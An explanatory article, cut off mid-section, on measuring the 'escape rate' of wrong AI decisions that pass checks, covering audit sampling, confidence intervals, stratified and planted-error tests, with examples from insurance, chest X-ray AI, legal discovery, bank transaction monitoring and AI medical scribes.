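# Measuring how many wrong AI decisions get past the checks: escape rates, backtests, outcomes and tolerances

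## What is an escape rate?

The escape rate of an AI decision system is the share of its released decisions that are wrong. Insurers, banks and hospitals use AI systems to make decisions that staff used to make, such as whether to pay a claim, grant a loan, close a fraud alert or report a scan as normal. They put the system's decisions through checks, such as fixed rules, confidence thresholds, a second model or a human reviewer, before releasing them. These checks catch some of the wrong decisions, but others still reach the customer or patient.

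The word "escape" has an older use in manufacturing. US aviation law, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), requires aircraft manufacturers to have procedures for "quality escapes", meaning products "released from the quality system and that do not conform" to the design data or the quality requirements. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) keeps the same wording. A faulty bracket that an inspector pulls off the line is a defect but not an escape. Software testers use the word in much the same way, for bugs that reach users. An AI decision likewise escapes when it has passed the checks but fails a standard written down beforehand.

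The aviation paragraph asks manufacturers to find, analyse and correct escapes, and it prescribes no rate. AI regulation does not appear to define an "escape rate" either, so an organisation that publishes one has to spell out what it counted. (Writers on AI safety also use "escape" for a model that breaks out of the sandbox, the closed environment in which its developers run it. That is an unrelated subject.)

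### From output to effect

An invented insurer uses AI to decide 100,000 claims a month. A *decision* is one output of the AI system that settles a case, here by paying or refusing a claim. A *check* is any step that can stop a decision or send it to a person before it takes effect. For example, a rule might compare the payment with the policy limit, a threshold might hold back any decision with a low model confidence score, a second model might reread the file, and a claims handler might review whatever the other steps flag. A decision that passes every check becomes a *released decision*, and the insurer pays the claim or sends the refusal letter. An *escape* is a released decision that is wrong by the insurer's written standard.

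A wrong AI decision counts as an escape if a human handler approves it, but not if the handler overturns it. The escape rate doesn't include mistakes in the decision the handler makes instead, because that decision is human. An insurer that wants to know how often its customers receive a wrong answer from any source has to measure the handlers' mistakes too.

When decisions go through several checks in a row, the overall escape rate is the product of the escape rates of each check. If a rule stops half of the wrong decisions and a reviewer stops half of the rest, a quarter get through. This works only if each rate is measured on the wrong decisions that reach that check. A reviewer who catches half the errors in a mixed pile may catch far fewer after a rule has removed the obvious ones.

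Errors that the checks catch are easier to count than escapes, and people sometimes report the number of catches as if it indicated how many errors escaped. But a rising number of catches might mean that the checks have improved or that the AI has become worse. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) examines the development history of a 21,000-line program written entirely by Anthropic's Claude models. In 15 of 105 recorded episodes of code-writing (14.3%), the AI made a real error that automated tests exposed before the code entered the project's permanent record. The AI had also written the tests, and eight of the fifteen errors were in the tests themselves, while four were in the program's own logic. None of the fifteen is an escape, and nobody can derive an escape rate from the 14.3% because it leaves out the errors that the tests missed.

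### The arithmetic

Say that 4% of the insurer's 100,000 decisions are wrong. The checks stop 75% of the wrong ones. They also stop 10% of the right ones, since no rule or reviewer is perfectly discriminating. A month then looks like this:

| | Stopped | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Right decisions | 9,600 | 86,400 | 96,000 |
| Total | 12,600 | 87,400 | 100,000 |

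The 1,000 escapes can be divided by three different totals. The *escape rate* is the number of escapes divided by the 87,400 released decisions, or 1.14%. Statisticians call this the false omission rate of the checks. Medical papers usually report its complement, the negative predictive value (NPV), which is the share of "normal" results that really are normal. The *miss rate* is the number of escapes divided by the 4,000 decisions that the checks should have stopped, or 25%. Statisticians call this the false negative rate, and its complement is called sensitivity or recall. Dividing the escapes by all 100,000 decisions gives the rate per decision made, 1.0%.

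In general, let *p* be the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong decisions that the checks stop, and *f* the share of right decisions that they stop by mistake. Then:

escape rate = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

miss rate = 1 − s

escapes per decision made = p(1 − s)

The formula for the escape rate is easier to think with in the form of odds. Among released decisions, the odds of wrong to right are

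[p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − s) / (1 − f)]

The left-hand bracket gives the odds that a decision is wrong before any checking, and the right-hand bracket is the factor by which the checks change those odds. For the insurer, the odds start at 1 to 24. The factor is 0.25 / 0.90, or about 0.28, so the odds among released claims are roughly 1 to 86. If *s* and *f* are equal, the factor is 1 and the checks don't change the escape rate, however many decisions they stop. For example, a reviewer who sends back half the files at random halves the number of escapes but leaves the escape rate at 4%.

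The escape rate can also change when the number of wrong decisions released stays the same. Suppose the insurer adds a poorly designed rule, so that the checks now stop half of the right decisions and still only 75% of the wrong ones. The same 1,000 wrong decisions are released, but among 49,000 decisions instead of 87,400, so the escape rate rises to 2.04%. The rate can also fall without any reduction in errors. If the insurer keeps the original checks but has the AI also settle 100,000 trivial claims, all correctly, and releases them all, the escape rate drops to 0.53%, although 1,000 customers still receive wrong decisions.

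The choice of ratio depends on the question. A customer who has a letter from the insurer should care about the 1.14%, since that is the chance that a randomly chosen released decision is wrong. An engineer tuning the checks learns more from the 25%. The number of escapes per decision made is convenient for budgeting, because multiplying it by the month's volume gives the number of mistakes to correct.

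The 4% in this example is assumed. A real insurer does not know this figure and has to look for wrong decisions among those it has already released. It can draw an *audit sample* of released decisions, picked at random with known probabilities, and give each one a *reference review*, a careful second judgement that it treats as the truth when counting escapes. It can run a *backtest*, in which the system decides past cases that were not used to build or tune it and staff score the results against known answers. Or it can use *outcomes analysis*, which compares the system's decisions with what later happened. It then judges the measured rate against a *tolerance*, the highest escape rate it has said in advance that it will accept. It has to keep measuring because of *drift*, a change over time in the cases, the system, the checks or the reviewers that alters the measured rate. One way to detect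 drift is an *anytime-valid test*, a statistical test that staff can read after every new case without raising its false-alarm rate.

### The same misses over different totals

Chest X-rays provide real data on how far the ratios can differ. Several companies sell software that sorts the films into normal and abnormal. Its advocates propose that a radiologist read the films the software flags, and that the rest go out with an automatic "normal" report. Each "normal" label would then be a released decision, and each abnormal film with that label would be an escape. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews eleven studies of such systems and tabulates the hits and misses of each.

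*Post-deployment performance of a deep learning algorithm* (AlJasmi, Ghonim and colleagues) is the largest study, covering 1,309,443 films from 33 visa-screening centres in the United Arab Emirates between January 2021 and June 2022. The software labelled 936,478 films normal, and the reporting radiologist disagreed on 737 of those. That is an escape rate of 0.08%, or an NPV of 99.92%, the figure given in the abstract. But the radiologists found only 19,602 abnormal films in total, so the software missed 3.8% of the abnormal films, or about one in 27.

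The 0.08% escape rate is low largely because visa applicants are mostly healthy adults of working age. AlJasmi and colleagues note that a program that called every film normal would have reached an NPV of 98.5%. Its escape rate would be 1.5%, which may sound tolerable even though the program would miss every sick person.

At the other extreme, a Danish study by Plesner, Müller and colleagues, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested a commercial tool on the chest X-rays of 1,529 hospital patients, 1,100 of whom had abnormal X-rays. The tool caught all but ten of the abnormal X-rays, but it labelled only 130 X-rays normal, 120 of them correctly.

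| | Abnormal share of all films | Films labelled normal | Abnormal films among them | Escape rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlJasmi and colleagues | 1.5% | 936,478 | 737 | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| Same films, all labelled normal | 1.5% | 1,309,443 | 19,602 | 1.5% | 100% |
| Plesner and colleagues | 72% | 130 | 10 | 7.7% | 0.9% |

The share of abnormal films missed by the Danish tool was a quarter of the Emirati tool's, but its escape rate was nearly a hundred times higher. The odds formula explains this, with *p* now the share of films that are abnormal. Sorting by the software multiplied the odds of abnormality by about 0.05 in the Emirates and about 0.03 in Denmark, so the Danish tool did slightly better on this measure. But the starting odds were about 170 times higher in Denmark.

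This can also be seen within a single country. Among the Emirati applicants aged 18 to 35, the escape rate was 0.06% and the miss rate was 4.4%. Among those over 65, screened with the same software, the escape rate was five times as high, at 0.30%, but the miss rate was only 1.7%. The published percentages imply that about 1% of the younger group's films were abnormal, against about 6% of the older group's. The software therefore looks worse for older applicants if the groups are ranked by escape rate, but better if they are ranked by miss rate.

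These figures are somewhat doubtful. Vasilev and colleagues rate both studies at high risk of bias. The Emirates study treated one radiologist's opinion of each film as the truth, and no second radiologist reviewed the films where the software disagreed. Half of the paper's ten authors work for Qure.ai, which makes the software. The study also left more than 93,000 films out of both denominators because the software returned no result for them. In Denmark, two thoracic radiologists judged every film without seeing the AI's result, and a third settled their disagreements. That is a better standard, but ten misses are too few to estimate either Danish rate precisely.

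The review's table should also be read with care, because Vasilev and colleagues worked out most of the counts from percentages in the original papers. For the Emirates, they arrived at 749 missed films where the original prints 737, a difference that hardly matters. Their counts matter much more for *Autonomous AI for Multi-Pathology Detection in Chest X-Rays* (Subramanian, Jaikumar and colleagues, 2025), a study of a system in use across 17 Indian healthcare organisations. According to the review, that system labelled 1,010,825 films normal, of which 1,011 were abnormal, and caught only 2,022 abnormal films. Those counts would give an escape rate of 0.10%, close to the Emirati figure, and a miss rate of 33%.

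This example would be a very good illustration of why denominators matter, but it isn't reliable. Subramanian and colleagues give no count of missed films. They report an NPV of 99.9% and a recall of 99.6%, which means a miss rate of 0.4%. On the reviewers' counts, 0.3% of the films were abnormal, but the percentages in the original paper are consistent with one another only if the share was between 10% and 30%. The original paper is not reliable enough to settle the matter, since its table of results after deployment includes recall figures above 100% for two conditions, which is impossible. Still, an NPV of 99.9% is compatible with a miss rate of 0.4% and with one of 33%, so a buyer who hears only the NPV cannot tell what share of abnormal films the system misses.

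### What counts as one decision

The rate also depends on the size of the unit. In a second part of the study of the AI-written program, Leith checked what the AI had told its user during the work. OpenAI's coding model Codex broke the 678 responses in the history into separate statements, and Claude and Codex then independently graded a sample of the statements against the code and the session records. By Claude's grading, 94.3% of the plain checkable facts, 91.1% of the explanations of how existing code worked and 89.3% of the fault diagnoses were accurate.

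The error rate is much higher when counted by response: 23.0% of the responses contained at least one inaccurate fact, explanation or diagnosis (21.6% when Codex graded the same responses). The 94.3% and the 23.0% describe the same AI behaviour, counted by statement and by response. If each statement is wrong with probability *q*, independently of the others, then a response of *k* statements contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. At an error rate of 5.7% per statement, this probability is 21% for four statements and 44% for ten.

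Real errors seem to cluster slightly, with some responses containing two or three. Claude marked 6.6% of statements as inaccurate across facts, explanations and diagnoses, and it graded roughly five statements per response. If errors were independent, a little over a quarter of responses would contain at least one, but the observed share was 23.0%. That share may be too low, because the graders scored about 3,900 of the 6,818 statements that Leith judged most prominent, and a response whose only error was in an ungraded statement would count as error-free.

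The right unit depends on how the output is used. Somebody deciding whether to believe a particular sentence needs the rate per statement, and somebody who acts on whole responses needs the rate per response. The insurer needs the rate per claim, because a decision is defined as one output that settles a case. A claim for storm damage may list the roof, the carpets and a freezer full of food, and the AI may assess each item separately, but the customer receives one settlement, which is wrong if the assessment of the carpets is wrong. Counting by item would produce a lower, more flattering rate from the same letters. An insurer may well want both figures, so long as it never compares this month's rate per item with last month's rate per claim.

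### What counts as wrong, and how wrong

All of this presupposes a standard that separates right decisions from wrong ones, and the standard can move the escape rate as much as the denominator can. The ten films that the Danish tool missed are a good example. According to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, nine of them showed subtle and unremarkable findings, such as an extra rib or slight wear in the spine. The tenth showed faint signs of pneumonia, and the researchers classed that miss as critical. If every abnormality counts, the escape rate is 10 in 130, or 7.7%. If only critical findings count, it is 1 in 130, or 0.8%. The release also quotes Louis Plesner, a co-author, as saying that the team could not find a film on which the algorithm had made a major mistake, so even the line between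 a major miss and a minor one seems to have been negotiable. (The hospital's own report had called the pneumonia film normal too.)

Leith had the same difficulty with the AI's proposals for fixing faults in the program. If a proposal has to be adopted and work to count as accurate, 79.4% were accurate. But the user rejected 107 proposals, sometimes because of cost or risk rather than because they were incorrect. Excluding those 107 raises the figure to 93.4%. An insurer similarly has to decide whether a decision is wrong if it pays the right amount under the wrong clause of the policy. Reasonable people could answer either way, but they need to answer before they start counting, because the temptation to reclassify decisions is strongest once they know the number.

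A plain count also gives every escape the same weight. A misspelt street name on a payment letter and the refusal of a valid claim each count as one of the insurer's 1,000 escapes, if the written standard treats both as errors. Two months could have the same escape rate of 1.14% even if one had ten wrongful refusals and the other had five hundred.

The Danish group measured how much this can matter in a later study of 1,961 patients, which RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) describes. The hospitals' radiology reports had described 158 abnormal films as unremarkable. The researchers adjusted the AI's threshold until it also missed 158, and a chest radiologist then graded every miss without knowing whether it came from the AI or the report. A miss was clinically insignificant if the radiologist would have mentioned the finding but expected nobody to act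 on it, and clinically significant if the radiologist would have expected some action. It was critical if the finding called for an immediate phone call to the referring doctor, a check of the patient's file or an explicit request for follow-up imaging.

The AI and the radiologists had the same number of misses by design, so the comparison depended on how serious the misses were. HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray* gives critical miss rates of 2.2% for the AI and 1.1% for the radiologists, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The rates of clinically significant misses were 4.1% and 3.6%, which is no clear difference. Plesner's explanation is that radiologists interpret a film in light of the patient's situation and the AI does not. According to the RSNA release, an AI that issues normal reports on its own therefore has to be more sensitive than a radiologist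 just to maintain the standard of care. At thresholds that caught at least 98% of the abnormal films, the AI made fewer critical misses than the radiologists' reports and could clear 24.5% to 52.7% of the unremarkable films.

An organisation can build severity into the measure in two ways. It can assign a loss to each kind of error, add up the losses from all the escapes and divide by the number of released decisions. This gives a single average, but the result depends heavily on the relative losses assigned. If one wrongful refusal counts as much as a hundred misspelt addresses, an insurer can offset a few more refusals by fixing its address software. Alternatively, the organisation can keep a separate escape rate for each grade of severity, always dividing by the number of released decisions, and set a separate tolerance for each. Separate rates seem the better choice wherever some errors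 do serious harm, although the rates for the rarest grades are then based on very few cases.

The grades are forecasts of harm. The Danish radiologist judged what a doctor should have done about each missed finding, but did not observe what happened to the patient. This is typical of the field. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found none that assessed patient outcomes.

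## How can the rate be estimated when nobody has rechecked the decisions?

The insurer has 87,400 released claims and no record of which ones are wrong. Rechecking them all at half an hour each would take about 270 people a month, which would defeat the purpose of using the AI. Instead, the insurer can recheck a random sample of a few hundred or a thousand claims and use the results to estimate a range for the rate among all 87,400.

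### A random audit, step by step

The insurer starts by listing every decision it released in the month, including those a handler approved, with one line per claim. A claim missing from the list cannot be sampled, so the insurer should check the total against the payments and refusal letters that went out.

A random number generator then picks 1,000 lines, each with an equal chance of selection. A supervisor who picks files by hand tends to favour short or odd ones, and nobody can work out afterwards what chance each file had. The draw should come after the decisions have gone out, so that no one can take extra care over the claims in the sample.

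Next comes the reference review. The reviewer receives the claim file without the AI's decision and works out the right answer afresh, and someone else compares the two. The US magistrate judge Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, ordered similar blinding for lawyers who check what their document searches have missed. An expert reads 3,000 documents in a single pile, with no sign of where each came from or how anyone classified it before. The insurer can do the same by mixing some stopped decisions into the pile. (Reviewers make mistakes too, and those mistakes can distort the estimate.)

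Reviewers need to judge every file in the sample. Relativity, which sells AI software for reviewing legal documents, leaves skipped documents out of its statistics, so its *Prompt Criteria validation statistics* urges customers not to skip any. Reviewers are most likely to skip the hard files, where errors are probably most common. If 20 of the insurer's 1,000 files are skipped and the other 980 contain 11 escapes, the rate in the full sample could be from 1.1% to 3.1%.

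Say that all 1,000 files get a verdict and 11 are escapes. The estimate is 1.1%, but another draw might have turned up 7 or 16. The usual way to express this uncertainty is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval. Its lower limit *L* and upper limit *U* are the rates that satisfy

P(11 or more escapes in 1,000 reviews, if the true rate is L) = 2.5%

P(11 or fewer escapes in 1,000 reviews, if the true rate is U) = 2.5%

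Here *L* is 0.55% and *U* is 1.96%, which corresponds to about 480 to 1,710 wrong decisions among 87,400 claims. The interval is called "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution instead of a bell-curve approximation, which works poorly when escapes are few. Such intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, and usually more often. As Relativity points out, they are also lopsided near 0% and 100%, because an estimate of 1.1% can be several points too low but at most 1.1 points too high.

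The precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of decisions reviewed rather than the share. A thousand reviews give nearly as precise an estimate for ten million claims as for 87,400. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many reviews.

### Complaints and flagged cases

The insurer already has cheaper lists of mistakes, such as upheld complaints. If one wronged customer in ten complains, the 1,000 escapes lead to 100 valid complaints, and the escape rate appears to be 0.11%. To correct for this, the insurer would have to know what share of wronged customers complain, and it would need the audit to find that out. Customers who are overpaid seldom complain, and the share also changes for reasons unrelated to the AI. For example, a new complaints button on the website might double the number of complaints in a week.

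Rechecking only suspicious cases, by contrast, overstates the error rate. In a table of studies that rescreened cervical smears, the US public health agency CDC lists an error rate of 0.28% for 3,962 smears from one year's random and targeted rescreening at a university hospital. It lists a rate of 70.7% for 351 negative smears from 143 women diagnosed with high-grade lesions within five years. The two studies may not have counted errors in the same way, but that is unlikely to explain a factor of 250. Smears from women who later become ill are far more likely to contain something that the first reader missed. Rechecking these smears is a good way to learn how misses happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often they happen across all smears.

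### When the sample contains no escapes

Suppose the insurer reviews 300 released claims and finds nothing wrong with any of them. The estimate is 0%, which nobody should believe. If the true rate is *p* and the reviews are independent, the chance that *n* reviews contain no escape is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance is just 5%:

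(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 reviews, *p* is 1.0%. A handy approximation is 3 divided by *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. (Software that prints a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval will give 1.2%, since it allows only 2.5% on each side.)

Turned round, the formula gives the number of clean reviews that a claim requires:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

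The insurer needs 299 reviews without an escape to support "below 1%", and 2,995 to support "below 0.1%". At half an hour a file, the first takes about 150 hours and the second about 1,500.

Good systems often fail this test. A system with a true escape rate of 0.5%, half the limit, passes the 299-case test only 22% of the time, since 0.995^299 is 0.22. Even at 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, a system fails about one time in four. So a failed test does not show that the rate is above 1%. If the insurer instead reviews 473 claims and allows one escape, the 0.5% system's chance of passing rises to 32% at the same level of confidence. The insurer has to choose between the two versions in advance. If it reviews 299 claims, finds an escape and only then extends the review to 473, it no longer has 95% confidence in the result. Repeated audits cause the same problem.

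### Putting the reviews where the errors are

In a simple random audit of a thousand claims, most of the claims reviewed were never in much doubt. The AI's confidence score can help identify the doubtful ones. Suppose 7,400 of the insurer's 87,400 released claims have low confidence scores and 10% of them are escapes, while the other 80,000 have high scores and 0.325% are escapes. The low-score group then contains 740 escapes and the high-score group contains 260.

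In a *stratified* audit, the insurer draws a separate random sample from each group, or stratum. For a fixed number of reviews, the estimate is most precise if each stratum's share is proportional to

N × √(p(1 − p))

where *N* is the number of claims in the stratum and *p* its escape rate. This comes to 2,220 for the low-confidence claims and about 4,553 for the others, so about 328 of the 1,000 reviews should go to the first group. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one draw to another, falls from 0.34 to 0.25 percentage points. A simple random audit would need almost 1,900 reviews to do as well.

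| How the insurer draws 1,000 reviews | Low-confidence claims | High-confidence claims | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 85 | about 915 | 0.34 |
| Stratified, in proportion to size | 85 | 915 | 0.33 |
| Stratified, half and half | 500 | 500 | 0.26 |
| Stratified, best split | 328 | 672 | 0.25 |
| Stratified, nearly all low-confidence | 900 | 100 | 0.53 |

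The insurer doesn't know the two escape rates beforehand, so it has to guess them, perhaps from last month's audit. The guess doesn't have to be good, because splitting the reviews evenly between the two groups works nearly as well as the best split. But putting almost all the reviews into the suspicious group is worse than not stratifying at all, because the estimate for the 80,000 confident decisions is then based on only 100 reviews.

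The insurer can't just count the escapes in a stratified sample and divide by 1,000. Say that it finds 33 escapes among the 328 low-confidence claims and 2 among the 672 others. The raw share is 3.5%, three times the true rate, because the sample is deliberately full of doubtful claims. Each escape has to count for the number of claims that it stands for, which is one divided by its chance of entering the sample. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

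estimated escape rate = (1/N) × Σ (y / π)

The sum runs over the reviewed claims. *N* is now the total of 87,400, *y* is 1 for an escape and 0 for a correct decision, and *π* is the claim's probability of selection. A low-confidence claim was selected with probability 328/7,400, so each escape found in that group represents 22.6 claims. A high-confidence claim was selected with probability 672/80,000, so each escape found in that group represents 119. The estimated total is 33 × 22.6 + 2 × 119, or about 983 escapes, which gives an estimated rate of 1.12%.

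The weights work for any sampling design that gives every released claim a known, nonzero chance of selection, so the insurer could draw large claims more often than small ones. But if the design excludes a group, such as claims under £50, no weighting can account for the errors in that group.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the claims the AI was most confident about. Reviewers found two escapes in a sample of 672, which is consistent with anywhere from about 30 to 860 escapes among all 80,000 confident claims. A third escape in the sample would have raised the estimated rate for the whole month by 0.14 percentage points.

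### Why the miss rate needs the stopped decisions too

An audit of released claims gives the escape rate but not the miss rate, which is the number of escapes divided by the number of decisions the checks should have stopped. Most of those decisions are among the 12,600 that the checks did stop, but the insurer doesn't know how many of the 12,600 were wrong. Most were right, and the true miss rate is 25%. If the insurer assumed that all 12,600 were wrong, its estimate of 983 escapes would give a miss rate of 983 in 13,583, or 7%.

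So the insurer needs a second sample, drawn from the stopped decisions. If it draws 500 and the reference review finds 119 of them wrong, about 3,000 of the 12,600 stopped decisions were wrong. The estimated miss rate is then 983 / (983 + 3,000), or 24.7%.

Lawyers have had the same problem. ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic legal documents, warns that sampling only the discarded documents can overestimate recall, which is one minus the miss rate. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers marked as relevant and those that they read and rejected. Gilbert had ordered samples of 500 documents from those found relevant, 500 from those that a human reviewer had rejected and 2,000 from those that the software had excluded unread. To estimate recall, the parties scale up the number of relevant documents in each sample to the size of its group. This is the Horvitz–Thompson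 calculation, although the order doesn't use the name.

Under the order, a recall of 70% to 80%, or a miss rate of 20% to 30%, is consistent with an adequate review. The range is a guide rather than a strict threshold, because it also matters whether the missed documents contain anything new or important.

### Errors that come in clumps

The formulas for the interval and the zero-failure bound assume that each review is independent evidence, which isn't true when errors share a cause. Suppose the insurer's AI is an agent that settles claims in runs of 20 and carries its reading of a policy from one claim to the next. If it misreads the storm clause at the start of a run, it may get all 20 claims wrong. An auditor might find it convenient to sample 50 complete runs, but those 1,000 claims would provide less information than 1,000 claims drawn individually.

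Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of claims reviewed per run, and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in the same run, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the claims in a run are always all right or all wrong. With 20 claims per run and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. The 1,000 reviews are then equivalent to about 345 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.34 to 0.57 points. If *ρ* is 1, 300 clean reviews from 15 runs count as only 15 observations, and the upper bound is 18% instead of 1%.

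Drawing single claims from the full list avoids most of this, since few of them will share a run. The sample then gives a fair picture of the month it came from, but it is a weaker guide to the next month. If one misread clause caused 400 of the 1,000 escapes, the next month's rate depends heavily on whether the AI misreads that clause again, and reviewing more of this month's claims can't show whether it will.

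A single case can also contain several errors. In the history of the AI-written program, Leith found two or more inaccurate statements in about 8% of the AI's responses. If every response had five statements and errors were independent, the same overall error rate would produce about half that share. Some of the gap must come from long responses, which have more statements that can be wrong, but some of it probably comes from single misunderstandings that each caused several errors. An auditor who reads 200 responses of five statements each therefore has fewer than 1,000 independent observations to use in the formulas. If *ρ* within a response is 0.1, the design effect is 1.4 and the statements are equivalent to about 714 independent ones. They would be equivalent to only 200 if every response were wholly right or wholly wrong.

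### Planting known errors

Another approach is to plant wrong decisions and see whether the checks stop them. The insurer might take 200 old claims with known answers, attach a wrong decision to each, and mix them into the queue of real claims. If the checks stop 150, they catch 75% of the planted errors, with an exact interval of 68% to 81%. The insurer already knows the planted decisions are wrong, so the test needs no reference review, and it can include rare and serious errors that a random sample would hardly ever contain. For example, if a rule that should block payments above the policy limit has been off since the last software update, a few planted claims will show this the same day.

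The test measures how well the checks catch errors of the planted kind. It can't give an escape rate by itself, because that also depends on how often the AI is wrong. The number of escapes can be estimated from the number of real errors the checks stopped, but only if real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. If the checks catch 75% of planted errors and stopped 3,000 real ones, that assumption implies 4,000 real errors, of which 1,000 escaped. There is little reason to expect the assumption to hold, because people tend to invent recognisable errors, such as a payment with an extra zero. If the checks catch only 60% of real errors, the same 3,000 catches imply 5,000 real errors and 2,000 escapes. A random audit would reveal this difference, which the planted test can't detect.

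Planted errors also have to stay out of the real counts. Programmers plant faults in code to see whether their tests fail, a practice called mutation testing, and the AI in Leith's study did this too. Leith found that these episodes looked identical in the AI's logs to real mistakes: a test fails, an edit follows and the test passes. Another AI had to read the surrounding conversation to tell them apart, and a human who checked the episodes it classed as defects found that it had misclassified two. The insurer should label its planted claims where the checks can't access the labels, and stop any that get through before it pays them.

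### The same audit in law, medicine and banking

In US lawsuits, each side has to hand over the relevant documents it holds, often after software has searched millions of files. Lawyers call the files that were not selected the *null set*, and the share of those files that is relevant is the *elusion*. Elusion is the escape rate for documents instead of claims, and Relativity calculates it the same way for its AI reviewer.

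In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (2018), the plaintiffs wanted a drug company to run such a test after a keyword search, using a random sample of the null set with 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error. The company objected to the expense but offered no evidence of it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found the sample reasonable and proportionate to the large amount of money at stake.

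The usual formula gives a sample of about 2,400 documents for those terms, because it assumes the worst case, in which half the null set is relevant. A margin of two points would be useless to an insurer with an escape rate near 1%, but at that rate 2,400 reviews give a margin of about 0.4 points. A search can also have a low elusion rate and still miss many relevant documents. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois quotes a 2012 article by Christina Zachariason that defends a search in which under 5% of the sampled null set was potentially relevant. In a null set of a million documents, 5% would be 50,000, possibly more than the search had found.

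Medical laboratories audited negative results long before AI read any of them. Before a US laboratory reports its cervical smear results, federal rules require a senior member of staff to re-examine at least 10% of the cases its screeners called negative. These cases must be chosen at random from the total caseload and include patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. Federal guidelines add that the screeners shouldn't know which slides will be chosen. New York State's standard (Wadsworth Center, 2016) applies the 10% to each screener separately, so that the laboratory's average doesn't hide a careless screener.

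The rule is a sensible check because it corrects errors before they reach a patient, but it has two weaknesses as a measurement. First, if a laboratory adds slides from high-risk patients without recording how much more likely they were to be picked, it can't weight the results, and the error rate among the rescreened slides will probably be higher than among the rest. Second, re-examining a fixed percentage gives a much less precise estimate for a small laboratory than for a large one. A laboratory with 2,000 negatives a year re-examines 200, and if it finds no errors, the true rate could still be 1.5%. A laboratory with 100,000 negatives re-examines 10,000, and finding no errors would put the rate below 0.03%.

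Banks look for money laundering with software that raises an alert when a transaction crosses some threshold. An investigator then decides whether to report the transaction to the authorities. A suspicious transaction that causes no alert is an escape. Banks look for escapes by investigating a sample of transactions just under the threshold, which they call below-the-line or below-threshold testing.

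The best-documented example is U.S. Bank, which began testing transactions that fell below its alert thresholds in 2007. According to *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, the bank capped the number of alerts from the six most productive of its 22 detection rules, largely because it had too few investigators. In November 2011 its staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions tested over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the testing instead. FinCEN concluded that it did so because the tests kept exposing the problem.

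Federal prosecutors gave the range as more than 25% and up to 80% in their press release *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. When the bank later reviewed six months of transactions, it generated 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 reports, or about 9 for every 100 alerts. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the later review covered a different period and also addressed other gaps in the monitoring. Still, one would expect a far higher share of suspicious cases just under the line than further down. Sampling just under the line is therefore a good way to find out whether the line is in the wrong place, but to estimate the escape rate, a bank would have to sample the whole region below it, perhaps more heavily near the top, and weight the results.

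Regulators elsewhere also expect banks to look below the line, but don't say how many cases to draw. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), in *Transaction Monitoring Methods*, wants banks to make sure that algorithms for reducing false alarms don't suppress reportable activity. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), in *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), found that testing above and below the line was common among the banks it reviewed. One of those banks works much like the insurer in the example. Its machine learning model scores each alert and dismisses the low-risk ones with no human involved, and staff check a sample of the dismissals. The bank tracks the percentage of alerts that the model dismissed wrongly, which is in effect an escape rate, but HKMA does not give the figure.

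## What if the reviewer who grades the sample is wrong?

An audit counts every decision the reference reviewer calls wrong as an escape. If the insurer's reviewer marks 1 in 200 correct decisions as wrong, an audit of 1,000 claims will report about 5 false escapes alongside the 11 real ones. Reviewing more claims narrows the interval but does not remove this error. Reviewers also miss real mistakes, and two careful people may apply the same written standard differently.

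### One set of notes, several error rates

AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note, which a clinician then signs. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and examined the resulting 565 notes. The consultations were recordings of UK general practice with actors as patients, US outpatient encounters, and scenarios the researchers wrote.

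Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular type of mistake and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and set aside more than half of them as unimportant. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each checked the remaining 5,898 against the full transcript, with instructions to reject any they could defensibly reject. A third model decided the cases where the two disagreed. This left 618 proposed errors, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one of them.

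The researchers counted four kinds of error: facts missing from the note, facts that nobody had mentioned, facts recorded incorrectly, and irrelevant or misplaced text. For example, two of the scribes wrote up physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. The panel of models did not count a fact as missing if it appeared anywhere else in the note. It could also dismiss an error as immaterial, a defensible inference or normal note-writing practice.

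Fox and colleagues then tested how much the instruction mattered. They had Claude Opus 5 judge the 1,295 proposed errors in 115 of the notes again, this time telling it to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, however minor or arguable. The researchers call this instruction lenient because it accepts proposed errors more readily, which makes it a much stricter test of the scribes.

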